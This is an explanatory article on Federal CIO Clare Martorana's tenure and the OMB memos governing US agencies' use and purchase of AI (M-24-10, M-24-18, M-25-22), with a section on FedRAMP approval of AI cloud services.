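# Clare Martorana and US federal agency AI governance under OMB memo M-24-10

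## Clare Martorana's career, office and stated views on government AI

Clare Martorana was the fifth Federal Chief Information Officer (Federal CIO) of the United States, serving under President Joe Biden from March 2021 to January 2025. The Federal CIO oversees information technology policy and spending across federal agencies and is part of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) in the White House. During Martorana's tenure the job grew to include artificial intelligence, and her office led the drafting of M-24-10, an OMB memo that set the first binding government-wide rules on how agencies use AI. OMB's director, Shalanda Young, signed the memo, which was issued on 28 March 2024. OMB replaced it in April 2025, after the change of administration.

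OMB carries out the president's policies for running the government internally. Friedler and Selbst (2025), in *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda*, divide it into three arms, for budget, management and legislative review. The Office of the Federal CIO is one of five statutory offices on the management side and reports to a deputy director. The president appoints the Federal CIO without Senate confirmation, according to *Martorana Offers Transition Tips, Myklegard in Line for Acting CIO Role*, a report from the federal technology trade outlet MeriTalk.

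Much of the job's influence comes from its closeness to the budget. In OMB's *2024 Impact Report* (2024), a review of its own work, Martorana's office describes "desk officers" who join OMB's budget examiners in questioning agencies' requests for IT money. The Federal CIO also brings agency officials together in standing councils. But the job's authority has limits. Global Government Forum, a publisher and events organizer for civil servants, interviewed 13 members of the council of agency chief information officers for a study described in its publication *The power of partnerships* (2025). The study's recommendations included steps to increase the Federal CIO's authority.

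OMB memos bind agencies because Congress has given OMB the power to set such policy. One public commenter doubted that this power allowed OMB to order an agency to stop using an AI system. In *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use* (2024), its published response to comments on the draft memo, OMB cited two recent laws on government AI and older statutes that let it make binding policy on information technology. Other commenters wanted OMB to withhold budget approval from agencies that failed to comply. OMB declined to commit to that in advance, so M-24-10 was binding within the executive branch but carried no fixed penalty.

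Before joining the government, Martorana was president of Everyday Health and senior vice president and editor-at-large at WebMD, both consumer health websites, according to FedScoop's profile *Clare Martorana*. In 2016 she joined the Department of Veterans Affairs team of the US Digital Service, a White House unit of technologists, and started the department's program to modernize its online services. From 2019 she was chief information officer of the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency, which was still rebuilding after hackers stole its personnel security files in 2015. Her official biography, the Technology Modernization Fund's *Clare Martorana*, says she "stabilized and secured" the agency's operations. Neither biography mentions specialist work on AI before 2021.

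### How M-24-10 came about

When Martorana took office, OMB was already required to write government-wide guidance on AI. In late 2020 President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 13960, which set nine principles for agencies' use of AI and required agencies to list their uses. The same year Congress passed the AI in Government Act, which required OMB to seek public input and write guidance for agencies that would guard against bias and unintended consequences. OMB had still not produced a memo in 2022, when Congress largely repeated the requirement in the Advancing American AI Act and added that OMB should draw on Trump's principles.

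Much of the substance of M-24-10 came from elsewhere in the White House. In October 2022 the Office of Science and Technology Policy published the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, a non-binding white paper with five principles: safe and effective systems, protection from algorithmic discrimination, data privacy, notice and explanation, and access to a human alternative. Friedler and Selbst compare the Blueprint with M-24-10 and find matching categories of harm and, in places, identical sentences, including one on testing AI under real-world conditions. They contrast the Blueprint with the National Institute of Standards and Technology's AI Risk Management Framework, which OMB also had to consult and which lets each organization decide how much risk to tolerate. OMB followed the Blueprint and specified which harms agencies had to guard against. Sorelle Friedler helped write the Blueprint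 and contributed to the memo, so she has an interest in showing that one shaped the other, but the evidence of matching wording doesn't depend on her account.

Work on the memo began in May 2023, some months after ChatGPT's release had drawn public attention to AI. Federal News Network obtained parts of a second draft that September and reported that OMB had sent it to agency leaders for comment by 8 September. The draft was about 25 pages long and already contained the main parts of the final memo: a chief AI officer in each agency, a governance board, and an order to stop using AI that affected rights or safety unless the agency met minimum practices or had a waiver or extension. Anonymous agency officials mostly welcomed it, but one complained that OMB had not specified the qualifications for a chief AI officer, and a former official doubted that agencies could find the money.

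Biden signed Executive Order 14110, his main order on AI, on 30 October 2023. It directed OMB to issue the guidance within 150 days and to include practices from the Blueprint. OMB published its draft two days later, in Young's name, as the White House's *AI in Government Memo* (2023). The short gap suggests that OMB was already well into the work when the order gave it a deadline and extra authority.

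The public could comment from 2 November to 5 December. OMB counted 208 written submissions, though Conrad Stosz, director of AI in Martorana's office, told MeriTalk there were more than 250, including some from Microsoft, Google and OpenAI. Some commenters thought the definitions of risky AI were so broad that they would cover harmless uses. The draft had covered AI whose output was "a basis" for a decision affecting someone's rights, and the final text narrowed this to "a principal basis". Others worried that chief AI officers would have too much discretion to grant waivers, so OMB required them to recertify each waiver every year and publish a summary of it. OMB rejected a proposal for risk tiers modelled on the European Union's AI Act. It also left the qualifications of chief AI officers open because, it said, agencies differ too much in size and mission. The compliance deadline for agencies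 moved from 1 August in the September draft to 1 December 2024.

Vice President Kamala Harris announced the final memo on 28 March 2024. The White House *Fact Sheet* (2024) described it as OMB's first government-wide policy on the risks and benefits of AI. The memo, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Young, 2024), cites both laws and the executive order as its basis.

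Martorana's personal role in the memo is harder to establish than her office's. Friedler and Selbst state that the Office of the Federal CIO led the memo's development, in a footnote on its relative silence about privacy, which they attribute partly to a different OMB office handling that subject. MeriTalk named Stosz as a key player in formulating the memo and reported Stosz's statement at an IBM event in Washington on 9 November 2023 that the draft would set "absolute minimum thresholds" for risky uses. Martorana supervised this work, signed an article with Stosz explaining the draft, and chaired the council of agency chief AI officers that coordinated the memo's implementation. None of these accounts credits a particular provision to her or records what she argued for inside OMB.

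### Her stated views on AI

Martorana's last formal statement on AI as Federal CIO is the signed letter that opens the 2024 Impact Report, published on 12 December 2024. She lists AI third among four priorities, after cybersecurity and modernization and before digital services. "We're not just implementing AI — we're setting the global standard for its use," she writes. She presents AI as a way to streamline operations and make services more personal, and she expects investment in digital services to help restore the public's trust in government. She describes harm from adversaries who attack federal systems but names no specific risk from AI.

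A later chapter of the same report covers safeguards for people's rights and safety in more detail. However, the chapter is unsigned office text, and its claims, including that Executive Order 14110 was the most significant step any government had taken on AI, are not statements by Martorana. A two-page letter introducing a list of achievements is also an unlikely place for her to express doubts, and she had been more specific on earlier occasions.

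She made her most enthusiastic remarks about AI on 25 April 2023, shortly before drafting of the memo began, at an Alliance for Digital Innovation event in San Francisco. She described a person who searches online for how to apply for Medicare, the public health insurance program for older Americans, and gets 260 million results. "You need one answer that is the right answer," she said, as MeriTalk reported. She said six agencies handle 80 percent of the government's transactions, and proposed using AI to give better answers, starting with the 100 questions people most often ask those agencies. She called herself "super optimistic" that AI would help government leapfrog toward better services. She also said government would need "rules, regulations, and a framework" before it could operate effectively with AI, but did not say what the rules should prevent. That June, at a technology fair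 for federal staff, she urged colleagues to be open and share information, and said of technology in general, "The tech is not slowing down. We need to be speeding up" (Federal CIO Council, *Federal Tech Day 2023*, 2023).

*The Top 10 Things Federal Technology Leaders Should Know* (Martorana and Stosz, 2023), published on 11 December 2023 to explain the draft memo to agency officials, is the fullest treatment of risk under Martorana's name. Martorana and Stosz wrote that government has "a distinct responsibility" to manage the risks of AI when it makes decisions with serious consequences for people's lives. They distinguished these risks from the security and privacy risks that agencies already check before approving software. An AI system can pass a security review and still make ineffective, unfair, opaque or unlawful decisions, and they mentioned algorithmic discrimination and the need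 for people to be able to appeal. They argued for limiting the requirements to AI that controls or meaningfully influences an important decision or action, because agencies would waste effort by putting uses such as noise-cancelling headphones and spelling correction in text messages through the full set of checks.

Martorana and Stosz advised against blanket bans on generative AI, which produces text or images, but asked for adequate safeguards before its use. Federal News Network reported that the General Services Administration and the Environmental Protection Agency had both restricted their employees' use of ChatGPT earlier that year. The article recommends limiting access to specific services after assessing the risks of each, and it attributes that approach to the executive order. Because the article has two signatories and sets out official policy, it is better evidence of what Martorana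 was willing to defend in public than of her private opinion.

Martorana discussed her office and government AI in an interview at a London conference, which Global Government Forum published on 3 April 2024, days after the release of M-24-10, as *US federal CIO Clare Martorana on 'human-centred policymaking'* (2024). She said her office translates laws and executive orders into instructions that 430 agencies and bureaus can carry out. Policy writers tend to assume that every agency has the staff and tools to comply, she said, and "That's not true." She found agencies "all over the spectrum" on AI, with some years ahead of others and with different appetites for risk. She wanted responsibility to extend beyond the technology department, saying that under the new structure "it's everyone's job to manage the risk related to it." She was concerned about bias entering government processes and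 about the public not being informed of where agencies use AI.

In the same interview she raised another risk, which follows from her interest in websites. Developers train large language models, the systems behind chatbots, on whatever text is available, including federal web pages that nobody has updated for seven, eight or nine years. Old content is "actually informing how AI models are being built," she said. An agency could therefore mislead people through a chatbot it neither built nor bought, and the remedy was to clear out its own old pages. This qualifies her optimism of a year earlier, because AI can give a person the one right answer only if the government has published it.

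In the letter, the article and these interviews, Martorana does not discuss attackers' use of AI, agencies' dependence on a few suppliers, the loss of government jobs to automation, or the possibility that people could lose control of very capable systems. Loss of control was largely outside her remit, since M-24-10 governs agencies' own use of AI and not its development by companies. Her silence on AI-assisted attacks is more surprising, because she called cybersecurity "always job number one".

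Martorana said less about AI in public as she prepared to leave office. At a conference on customer experience in November 2024, ten days after Trump's re-election, she told reporters that cybersecurity was her top priority and an orderly handover her second. She also said that much federal processing still happens on paper, which she saw as the obvious place to look for efficiency. Nextgov/FCW's *How the federal CIO is prepping for the presidential transition* (2024) noted that Trump had promised to repeal Biden's AI order but included no comment from her on the subject. At the same event, she told MeriTalk that her successor should stay focused on cybersecurity and keep up the momentum on modernization. Her farewell post of 12 December, *Driving Digital Transformation Across Government for Lasting Impact* (Martorana, 2024), does not mention AI.

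In those weeks she stressed continuity. She credited the Obama and first Trump administrations with work that had helped her own office, and she expected the incoming officials to care about plain language, privacy and accessibility because the people she had worked with under Trump had. This was a reasonable expectation for digital services, where a law from Trump's first term was still driving the work. She did not extend it to the AI rules, which rested partly on an order the president-elect had promised to revoke.

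In her exit interview, which Global Government Forum published on 17 January 2025, Martorana mentioned AI mainly to show how much had changed since she started. She had taken office amid a pandemic and the SolarWinds hack, a breach of federal networks through a software supplier, and "we are now living in the time of AI." She spoke mostly about money and about partnerships between agencies and with other countries. She called the budget process "challenging, full stop", and said it had frustrated her to know how to solve a problem but have to struggle for a long time to put the solution in place. After leaving office, she again discussed the need for steady funding and cooperation with Congress in a podcast episode on government data, Audible's *Data is the Mission*.

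## What M-24-10 required of agencies that use AI

M-24-10 set safeguards for AI that could affect people's rights or safety, and it also encouraged agencies to adopt more AI. It required the largest agencies to publish strategies for removing barriers to AI. Agencies also had to share custom-built AI code, including trained models, unless the law, a contract or a risk such as a security problem prevented it.

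### Scope and exclusions

M-24-10 applied to nearly the whole executive branch, including independent regulatory agencies, which Executive Order 14110 had left out. It covered AI that agencies built, bought or already used. OMB took its definition of AI from a defense law and added that no system was too simple to count, but it excluded software that follows only rules written by people. The memo therefore covered a small statistical model trained on past cases to decide whether to deny someone a benefit, but not a fixed formula that made the same decision. Some commenters on the draft had asked OMB to cover automated decision systems by name, but OMB refused because such systems do not always rely on AI.

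The memo did not cover most research, or AI that an agency examines as a regulator. The largest exclusion was AI that is part of a national security system, a legal category that includes intelligence, weapons, military command and classified systems.

Intelligence agencies did not have to apply the minimum practices or publish an inventory of their AI uses, even for AI outside national security systems, though OMB encouraged them to follow the practices. The Department of Defense had to apply the practices outside national security systems, but it could report its AI uses as totals instead of individually.

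### Officers, boards, plans and the council

Each agency had 60 days, until 27 May 2024, to name a chief AI officer. In the 24 CFO Act agencies, the officer had to belong to the Senior Executive Service, the top ranks of the civil service, or hold an equivalent post. In other agencies the minimum was GS-15, the highest grade on the general pay scale. An agency could give the job to an existing official, such as its chief information officer, but only if that official had "significant expertise in AI". The chief AI officer advised the head of the agency and ran its program for managing AI risk. Only the chief AI officer could exempt a system from the safeguards, and the officer could not delegate that decision.

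CFO Act agencies had the same 60 days to convene an AI governance board. The deputy secretary had to chair it, with the chief AI officer as vice-chair, and the full board had to meet at least twice a year. Its members had to include officials responsible for budget, law, privacy, civil rights and procurement, among others. A deputy secretary can settle the dispute when a program office wants a system and a privacy office objects, which a chief AI officer often could not do alone.

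By 24 September 2024, 180 days after the memo, every agency had to publish either a plan for complying with it or a statement that the agency did not use covered AI and did not expect to. Agencies had to repeat this every two years until 2036. The strategies from CFO Act agencies were due on 28 March 2025.

Executive Order 14110 also told OMB to convene and chair a council of agencies to coordinate their use of AI, with the director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy as vice-chair. The council first met on 12 December 2023, according to *Agencies Are Implementing Management and Personnel Requirements* (2024), a review by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress. Under the memo, the council was to share templates, technical resources for testing, and lessons from agencies' experience. Martorana chaired the council, but it had no power to approve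 or reject an agency's AI system.

### Which systems needed safeguards

An AI system was rights-impacting if its output served as "a principal basis" for a decision or action that significantly affected a particular person's or entity's rights, opportunities or access to critical services. It was safety-impacting if its output produced an action, or was a principal basis for a decision, that could significantly affect human life or well-being, the environment, critical infrastructure or strategic assets. A system could still fall into either category when a person made the final decision, because its recommendation could be a principal basis for that decision. OMB did not specify how much an output had to influence a decision to qualify, which left agencies considerable room for judgment.

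To limit agencies' discretion, OMB listed purposes for which it presumed that AI affected safety or rights, with 14 entries in each list. The safety list includes controlling electrical grids, moving vehicles and deciding whether to summon first responders. The rights list includes face recognition by law enforcement, risk assessments of asylum seekers, screening of job applicants and decisions about eligibility for benefits. One entry on medical devices, diagnosis and health insurance appears in both lists.

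The lists had a lower threshold than the definitions. AI was presumed to meet a definition if it would "control or significantly influence" a listed activity, but an output can significantly influence a decision without being a principal basis for it. An agency could therefore argue that a listed system did not meet a definition. A system missing from the lists still needed the safeguards if it met a definition, so agencies had to review every current and planned use.

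### The fifteen minimum practices

Nine practices applied to both categories and six more to rights-impacting AI alone. All were due by 1 December 2024.

| | Rights-impacting and safety-impacting AI | Further practices for rights-impacting AI |
|---|---|---|
| Before use | Complete an impact assessment; test the system in real-world conditions; have an office outside the development work evaluate it | Assess effects on equity and mitigate discrimination; consult affected communities and the public |
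| During use | Monitor performance; review risks regularly; mitigate new risks; train operators; add human oversight for significant decisions; give public notice in plain language | Monitor for discrimination; notify people of adverse decisions; offer human review and a remedy; offer a way to opt out |

The impact assessment had to state what the agency expected to gain, who could be harmed and whether the data suited the task. If the benefits did not "meaningfully outweigh" the risks, the agency should not use the AI. Testing then had to show that the system worked in conditions close to real use. An agency that could not see the code or data of a system it had bought could send the system queries and study the answers, or give the vendor test data and obtain the results.

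Agencies had to keep checking each system after launch because both the system and its surroundings can change. People had to review it, with new testing, at least once a year and after any significant modification. If the risks rose above an acceptable level and the agency could not reduce them enough, it had to stop using the AI as soon as practicable.

### Determinations, waivers and extensions

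An agency that did not want to apply all the practices to a system had three options besides switching it off. One was for its chief AI officer to determine, based on a documented risk assessment of that specific system in its setting, that a system on OMB's lists did not meet either definition. This determination exempted the system from all the practices.

The officer could also waive one or more practices for a system after finding in writing that compliance would either increase the overall risk to rights or safety or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". Waivers did not need OMB's prior consent and had no fixed end date. The officer had to report each waiver and determination to OMB within 30 days, certify every year that it was still valid, and publish a summary where the law allowed.

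OMB could grant an agency an extension of up to one year for a particular use of AI that could not feasibly comply in time. The agency had to ask before 15 October 2024, explain the delay, describe its interim protections and give a plan for full compliance. OMB would not renew an extension.

### An invented example: flagging fraudulent claims

Suppose a benefits agency has a model that scores each claim for the likelihood of fraud. (The agency, the model and the figures below are invented.) When a claim scores above a threshold, the agency treats it as fraudulent and refuses to pay. Detecting fraudulent use of government services is on OMB's list of uses presumed to be rights-impacting, and the score is a principal basis for the refusal, so the model is rights-impacting. The chief AI officer would have a better argument for determining otherwise if investigators used the score only to choose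 which claims to read first, and decided each claim on its own evidence.

Before using the model, the agency writes its impact assessment, with a measurable aim such as fewer wrongful payments. It also examines the training data. If the data are past fraud findings, they reflect which claimants investigators chose to look into, and the model may learn those choices as well as the signs of fraud. The agency then tests the model on realistic claims and finds that it wrongly flags 2 in 100 honest claims from people under 65 but 6 in 100 from older people. Age is a protected characteristic, so the agency has to investigate the gap and mitigate any unlawful discrimination or harmful bias behind it. If it cannot adequately reduce the risk of unlawful discrimination, it has to stop using the model for decisions. The agency must also consult the public. Under a note in Young's memo that covers this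 case, it need not consult the target of a fraud investigation, but it should consider when to consult civil society groups or academics. Finally, an office that did not build the model reviews the assessment and the test results.

Once the model is running, the agency monitors its errors, including any differences between groups, and corrects new problems. It retests the model at least yearly and trains staff not to defer to the score automatically. It decides which refusals need a person to intervene and describes the model in its public inventory. Where practicable, the agency must also give claimants it refuses access to human review, which can be its existing appeals process.

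The agency does not have to let claimants opt out of the model. OMB exempted AI "solely used" to prevent, detect or investigate fraud, evidently because a person making a false claim would opt out. The exemption would no longer apply if the agency also used the model to set the size of payments. The agency must still tell claimants when the AI played a part in a decision against them, and the memo gives "deeming a transaction fraudulent" as an example of such a decision. This notice comes after the decision, so it does not let anyone avoid the check, and without it an honest claimant may not know there is an error to contest. The agency may delay the notice if it would interfere with an active law enforcement investigation.

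The memo imposed these duties on agencies but created no rights for the public, so a claimant who received no notice would need to rely on other law, such as the constitutional guarantee of due process.

### Objections and OMB's replies

Commenters on the draft feared that agencies could exempt AI used for policing or immigration by labeling it a national security system when its security purpose was trivial. Some wanted OMB to cover systems that serve both security and civilian purposes, and others wanted no special treatment for the military or intelligence agencies. OMB replied that Executive Order 14110 had reserved national security systems for a separate presidential memorandum, which would contain its own safeguards. This explains why OMB could not delete the exclusion. OMB added that federal law limits the label and that agencies should not apply it "lightly", which is less reassuring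 because the agency that benefits from the label is the one that applies it.

A related objection was that agencies would be judging themselves. The independent evaluation could come from the chief AI officer or another office in the same agency, provided that the evaluator had not been directly involved in developing the system. The chief AI officer was also responsible for promoting AI and granting waivers. Commenters proposed abolishing waivers or setting time limits on them, but OMB did neither. It also declined to require agencies to publish source code and training data, citing existing limits on the release of sensitive information.

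Some commenters wanted outright bans on uses such as predictive policing and emotion recognition. OMB answered that the memo already directed agencies not to use AI whose benefits failed to outweigh its risks. That answer overstates the memo, which says agencies "should not" use such AI but uses "must" in other provisions. The agency proposing to use the AI would also be the one to weigh its benefits and risks. OMB's rules made poor decisions easier to see, but they depended heavily on officials being willing to rule against their own agency's projects.

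Other commenters thought the rules were too demanding. They wanted more time, which OMB gave them. They also said that nobody could fully document the enormous datasets behind some models and that vendors would have to reveal trade secrets. OMB replied that "sufficient descriptive information" would be enough, but it kept some requirements for vendors' data because flawed training data can damage a system's later performance. It also limited the work on discrimination to data that agencies could readily obtain. This eased the burden and the privacy concerns, but an agency with no data on claimants' race would find it hard to detect a racial disparity.

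OMB rejected commenters' suggestion that FedRAMP, the program that approves cloud services as secure enough for federal use, approve AI products for every agency. Central approval would have reduced paperwork for companies and agencies, but OMB reasoned that the risk depends on the use as well as the product. Its example was a tool that summarizes text, which needs different testing when it summarizes news articles than when it reviews veterans' applications for benefits. This is a good reason for separate assessments, but they are still a burden for small agencies.

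### How far agencies complied

The White House and central agencies acted first. GAO examined 13 requirements of Executive Order 14110 on AI management and hiring that were due by the end of March 2024, and found in September that the responsible bodies had fully implemented all of them. These included convening the council and issuing M-24-10. Some were easy to satisfy. For example, a board that funds technology projects only had to consider giving priority to AI, and it did so verbally in two meetings. GAO did not examine whether agencies were applying the minimum practices. OMB said in its 2024 Impact Report that agencies completed every action due under the order in 2024 on schedule, but GAO lists a framework for FedRAMP as due in January 2024, and the responsible agency issued it on 27 June.

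The best evidence on individual agencies is *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates* (Wang, Suzgun and colleagues, 2025), a white paper by researchers at Stanford University and collaborators. They searched public websites for 266 agencies and subagencies, read the compliance plans and budget requests they found, and interviewed some chief AI officers anonymously. Their data end on 20 October 2024, before the minimum practices were due, so the study can show whether agencies had appointed people and published documents, but not whether the agencies' AI became safer or fairer.

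All 24 CFO Act agencies had publicly named a chief AI officer, as had 9 of 11 other large independent agencies. Only 80 of all 266 bodies (30 percent) had done so, but many of the 266 are subagencies whose parent department had an officer. Among parent agencies, 76 percent had publicly named one. Some agencies may have reported a name to OMB without publishing it.

Of the 80 officers, 71 already had another job, most often as chief information officer. Several told the researchers that holding both jobs was practical given the short deadline and lack of money, though officers in larger agencies saw advantages in a full-time post. Only the Department of Justice had appointed someone from outside government, a professor of computer science. The researchers found technology experience outside government for 45 officers, and only a minority of these had worked mainly on AI. Public biographies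 are incomplete, but these results raise doubts about whether every agency met OMB's requirement for significant AI expertise. One interviewee thought the council had too little knowledge of AI.

Agencies did better at publishing plans. All 24 CFO Act agencies published one, 19 of them by the deadline and the rest within weeks. Six of the 11 large independent agencies published either a plan or a statement that they used no covered AI, three of them late. In total, 30 of 35 agencies, or 86 percent, published one or the other. Wang and colleagues contrast this with the 12 percent of agencies that published plans under a 2019 order. The improvement is large, although the earlier plans were a different task because they concerned the regulation of AI.

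The researchers found 42 plans and 13 statements from agencies that they did not use AI. They inferred OMB's template from recurring wording in the plans, then scored each plan on 58 points. All the CFO Act agencies mentioned a governance board, as did 13 agencies not required to have one. The plans gave less detail on generative AI. Internal guidance appeared in 25 plans, but only 14 reported specific safeguards and 9 explained how those safeguards worked. Two-thirds of the plans identified barriers to using AI responsibly, commonly a lack of money, skilled staff or computing tools. The Treasury complained that federal definitions of AI kept changing. After some interviews, the researchers worried about "compliance theater", in which agencies satisfy the formal rules without much leadership on AI.

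The budget requests for fiscal year 2025 support the complaint about money. Only 94 of the 266 agencies mentioned AI activities, and 60 gave those activities separate funding. The Department of Defense asked for $435 million for its chief digital and AI officer. Elsewhere, the average request for a chief AI officer's operations was $270,000. Twenty agencies asked for staff for the officer, and those outside Defense requested one to nine posts each. Agencies may have planned to pay for some of the work from general technology budgets, which these figures would miss.

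The Impact Report from Martorana's office in OMB gives a much larger figure for investments, "$30 billion for Federal use of AI", including $70 million to implement M-24-10. That total is probably ten times too high. Nextgov's *Biden's $1.67 trillion budget boosts tech, AI* (2024) and FedScoop's *Biden administration requests $3B for federal AI application development, procurement and integration* both put the 2025 request for agencies' AI at about $3 billion. The White House's *Information Technology and Cybersecurity Funding* (2024), a chapter of that budget, contains the same $70 million for chief AI officers and safeguards, but it puts all civilian IT spending at only $75 billion. The AI research programs itemized in the White House's *Research and Development* (2024) come to about $3.1 billion, so adding all of them to the $3 billion would bring the total to only about $6 billion. These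 sums were also requests to Congress, not money agencies already had.

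## Rules for buying AI and approving cloud services

An agency that buys an AI system can carry out the minimum practices only as far as the vendor allows. If the benefits agency in the earlier example had bought its fraud model instead of building it, it would have needed access to the model, or test results broken down by age, to discover that the model wrongly flagged more older people. The contract would have had to guarantee that access or those results, because vendors have little reason to volunteer unfavorable results. Agencies buy much of their AI, so many of M-24-10's safeguards depended on contracts.

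OMB addressed AI purchasing in M-24-18, *Advancing the Responsible Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Young, 2024), issued on 24 September 2024. Martorana did not sign it, but her office listed it among the year's technology policies in OMB's Impact Report. The memo's one direct task for the Federal CIO, shared with the head of federal procurement policy, was to set up or choose a working group on recurring problems with agencies' AI purchases.

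The memo excluded national security systems, the intelligence agencies, and AI inside common commercial products, such as the spelling correction in an ordinary word processor. The last exclusion did not apply if an agency bought the word processor in customized form or used it mainly for its AI.

### What M-24-18 required

Each agency had to decide how officials would review planned AI purchases and when they should refer a decision to someone more senior. The review had to draw on relevant expertise, such as purchasing, privacy, civil rights, security and law. Chief AI officers had 180 days to report their progress to OMB. The council that Martorana chaired was to select material for agencies to share, such as sample clauses and lessons from successful and failed purchases.

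The strictest contract terms applied to rights-impacting and safety-impacting AI. Agencies had to obtain the information they needed to apply the minimum practices. Young wrote that this might include the system's performance for different demographic groups, the source and quality of its training data, its known limitations, and whether the vendor could see the data an agency entered. The contract had to give the agency enough access and time to test the system in realistic conditions, or require the vendor to supply detailed results. The agency had to choose the test data for its own evaluations and, where practicable, keep it from the vendor, who could otherwise tune the system to pass. Vendors had to report serious incidents as far as practicable, normally within 72 hours. If the AI affected people's rights, the contract had to ensure that the agency got any information it needed to notify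 them of decisions and handle appeals.

Contracts had to state who owned what, including data and models. OMB recommended as a best practice that contracts permanently ban vendors from using an agency's data, or the system's outputs, to train public or commercial AI. Vendors should keep agency information only when the contract reasonably required it.

OMB was also concerned about lock-in, where an agency can't easily leave a supplier, perhaps because no other company's software can use its data. Where relevant and practicable, vendors had to train agency staff, hand over data and models in a reusable form, and give the agency rights to code and models first produced under the contract. They also had to disclose their prices and charge no fee for moving data to a competitor.

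Generative AI needed separate terms because an agency that buys a chatbot for its whole staff can't list every use in advance. For general tools shared across an agency, vendors had to mark realistic AI-made images, audio and video so that people could identify them. They also had to document the model's training and the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful behavior. For systems that identify people by their faces or other physical traits, contracts were to address whether the vendor had collected its training data lawfully. Vendors of face recognition were to submit their systems to federal accuracy tests where practical.

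### How long it applied, and what replaced it

Under M-24-18, agencies had until 1 November 2024 to identify existing contracts for rights-impacting or safety-impacting AI, and until 1 December to bring them into compliance. New contracts for such AI also had to comply by 1 December. For all other AI, the memo applied only to contracts from solicitations (public requests for bids) issued on or after 23 March 2025, 180 days after the memo, and to contract extensions after that date.

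OMB rescinded M-24-18 on 3 April 2025. By then, its terms had applied to the riskiest AI for about four months and to other new solicitations for 11 days. Few agencies could have issued a solicitation and awarded a contract in so short a time.

The replacement was M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government*, by OMB's new director (Vought, 2025). It took effect for new solicitations 180 days later, on 30 September 2025, so for almost six months neither memo's contract terms bound new solicitations. Agencies could still choose to use such terms, and they remained subject to general purchasing, privacy and security rules.

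| Term | M-24-18 | M-25-22 |
|---|---|---|
| Training on agency data | Permanent ban on training public or commercial AI, as a best practice | Similar ban for non-public data, unless the agency explicitly consents |
| Testing | Detailed rights to test rights-impacting and safety-impacting AI; agencies free to disclose their methods and results | Rights to test extend to AI contracts generally; freedom to disclose covers only disclosure inside government |
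| Serious incidents | Vendor reports them, normally within 72 hours, where practicable | No specific term |
| Generative AI and biometrics | Detailed terms for each | No detailed terms; OMB to write guides |

M-25-22 kept much of M-24-18, including its protections against vendor lock-in, and a footnote repeats the earlier memo's list of fair pricing practices almost word for word. Its testing provisions became a more general right to test. The changes mainly hurt the public, which has less chance of learning how a system performed, and people affected by malfunctions that vendors do not have to report. M-25-22 still required contracts to secure compliance with the minimum practices, but those were now the practices in M-25-21. It also adopted a policy of maximizing the use of American AI.

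Greg Barbaccia, Martorana's successor as Federal CIO, explained the change in a statement from the White House (2025). He said agencies were falling behind in adopting AI, largely because of "unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated procurement processes." M-24-18 had barely begun to apply, so it can't have caused much of that delay.

### Approving cloud services

Most AI services need a security check as well as a contract, because they run on a company's own servers and hold federal data there. FedRAMP provides this check. An earlier Federal CIO established the program in a 2011 memo, and the General Services Administration (GSA), the government's main purchasing agency, runs it.

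Under the older process, an outside assessor compared a service with a standard set of security controls. An official at a sponsoring agency then decided whether the remaining risk was acceptable, and other agencies could reuse the assessment. A company could also seek provisional approval from the Joint Authorization Board, a panel of senior technology officials. A company with neither an agency sponsor nor the board's approval could not join the program, however secure its product. By mid-2024 the program covered just over 300 services, while OMB wanted agencies to have access to thousands.

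OMB replaced the Joint Authorization Board with a seven-member FedRAMP Board in May 2024 (Edwards, 2024, *OMB establishes FedRAMP Board*). On 25 July it issued M-24-15, *Modernizing the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP)* (Young, 2024). In Federal News Network's *OMB's new FedRAMP policy takes aim at the pain points*, Martorana's deputy, Drew Myklegard, explained that OMB issued the memo because agencies had mostly rented computing infrastructure in 2011 but now mostly bought software, which comes from many more companies.

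M-24-15 allowed FedRAMP's director to approve a service with no sponsor if several agencies were likely to use it. Agencies had to presume an existing approval was adequate, as a 2022 law required, unless they could show a need for more. FedRAMP was to allow trials of up to 12 months before full approval, automate its reviews and accept some private security certifications. Companies could generally change an approved service without asking first. The Federal CIO represented OMB at meetings of FedRAMP's new board, but neither the CIO nor the board approved individual services.

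### The priority for AI

A month before M-24-15, FedRAMp issued a framework for emerging technology that let some AI services move up its queue. According to GSA's *Making access to AI a priority* (2024), four kinds of service qualified: chat interfaces, tools for writing and debugging code, image generators, and interfaces that let agencies build these abilities into their own systems. GSA expected to prioritize up to 12 services at first. They would start the normal approval process sooner but would still have to complete all of it.

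A company also had to prove demand under the points system in FedRAMP's *Emerging Technologies Prioritization Criteria and Guidance* (2024). Each current federal customer, or agency willing to sponsor the service, counted for one point. Each approved cloud service that used the company's service counted for half a point, and each potential customer for a quarter. A service needed three points and at least one current customer. The rule kept out speculative products, but it also favored companies already selling to government.

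Vendors had to describe their models' intended uses and limits in "model cards". After public comment, FedRAMP dropped a draft proposal to score models on set benchmarks. Vendors could use government data for general AI training only if the agency opted in.

It is unclear how many services gained approval this way. FedRAMP launched a redesign called 20x in March 2025, and that August it announced a new AI priority without mentioning the 2024 framework. FedRAMP (2025) limited the new priority to conversational AI for routine use by federal workers, and required demand from at least five CFO Act agencies or a recommendation from the council of chief information officers. The 2024 framework had only changed a company's place in the queue, but the new priority put the chosen services through 20x, which relied on automated evidence of security instead of long written descriptions and needed no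 agency sponsor.

OpenAI's ChatGPT Enterprise was the first service on the list, with completion planned by early November 2025. It evidently missed that date, because GSA's *AI in Action* (2025), published on 31 December, still gave January as the expected date for the first three approvals. FedRAMP's *Gemini for Government* listing shows that Google's service was certified on 21 January 2026 at the low level, meant for data whose loss would do limited harm. It gives the path as "Program", the route without a sponsor that M-24-15 created. OpenAI (2026) announced approval at the next level, moderate, on 27 April.

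### Speed and caution

GSA calls approval one of the biggest hurdles to federal use of AI because it takes so much time and money. Repeating the same security review at dozens of agencies costs more but does not necessarily make services safer. Barbaccia argued in Federal News Network's *CIO council building list of 'top-tier' services amid FedRAMP reforms* (2025) that a company should be able to complete an automated review once and then sell to many agencies. Faster approval could also improve security, because, as Young had reasoned, commercial cloud services free agencies from running their own systems and leave more staff and money for security.

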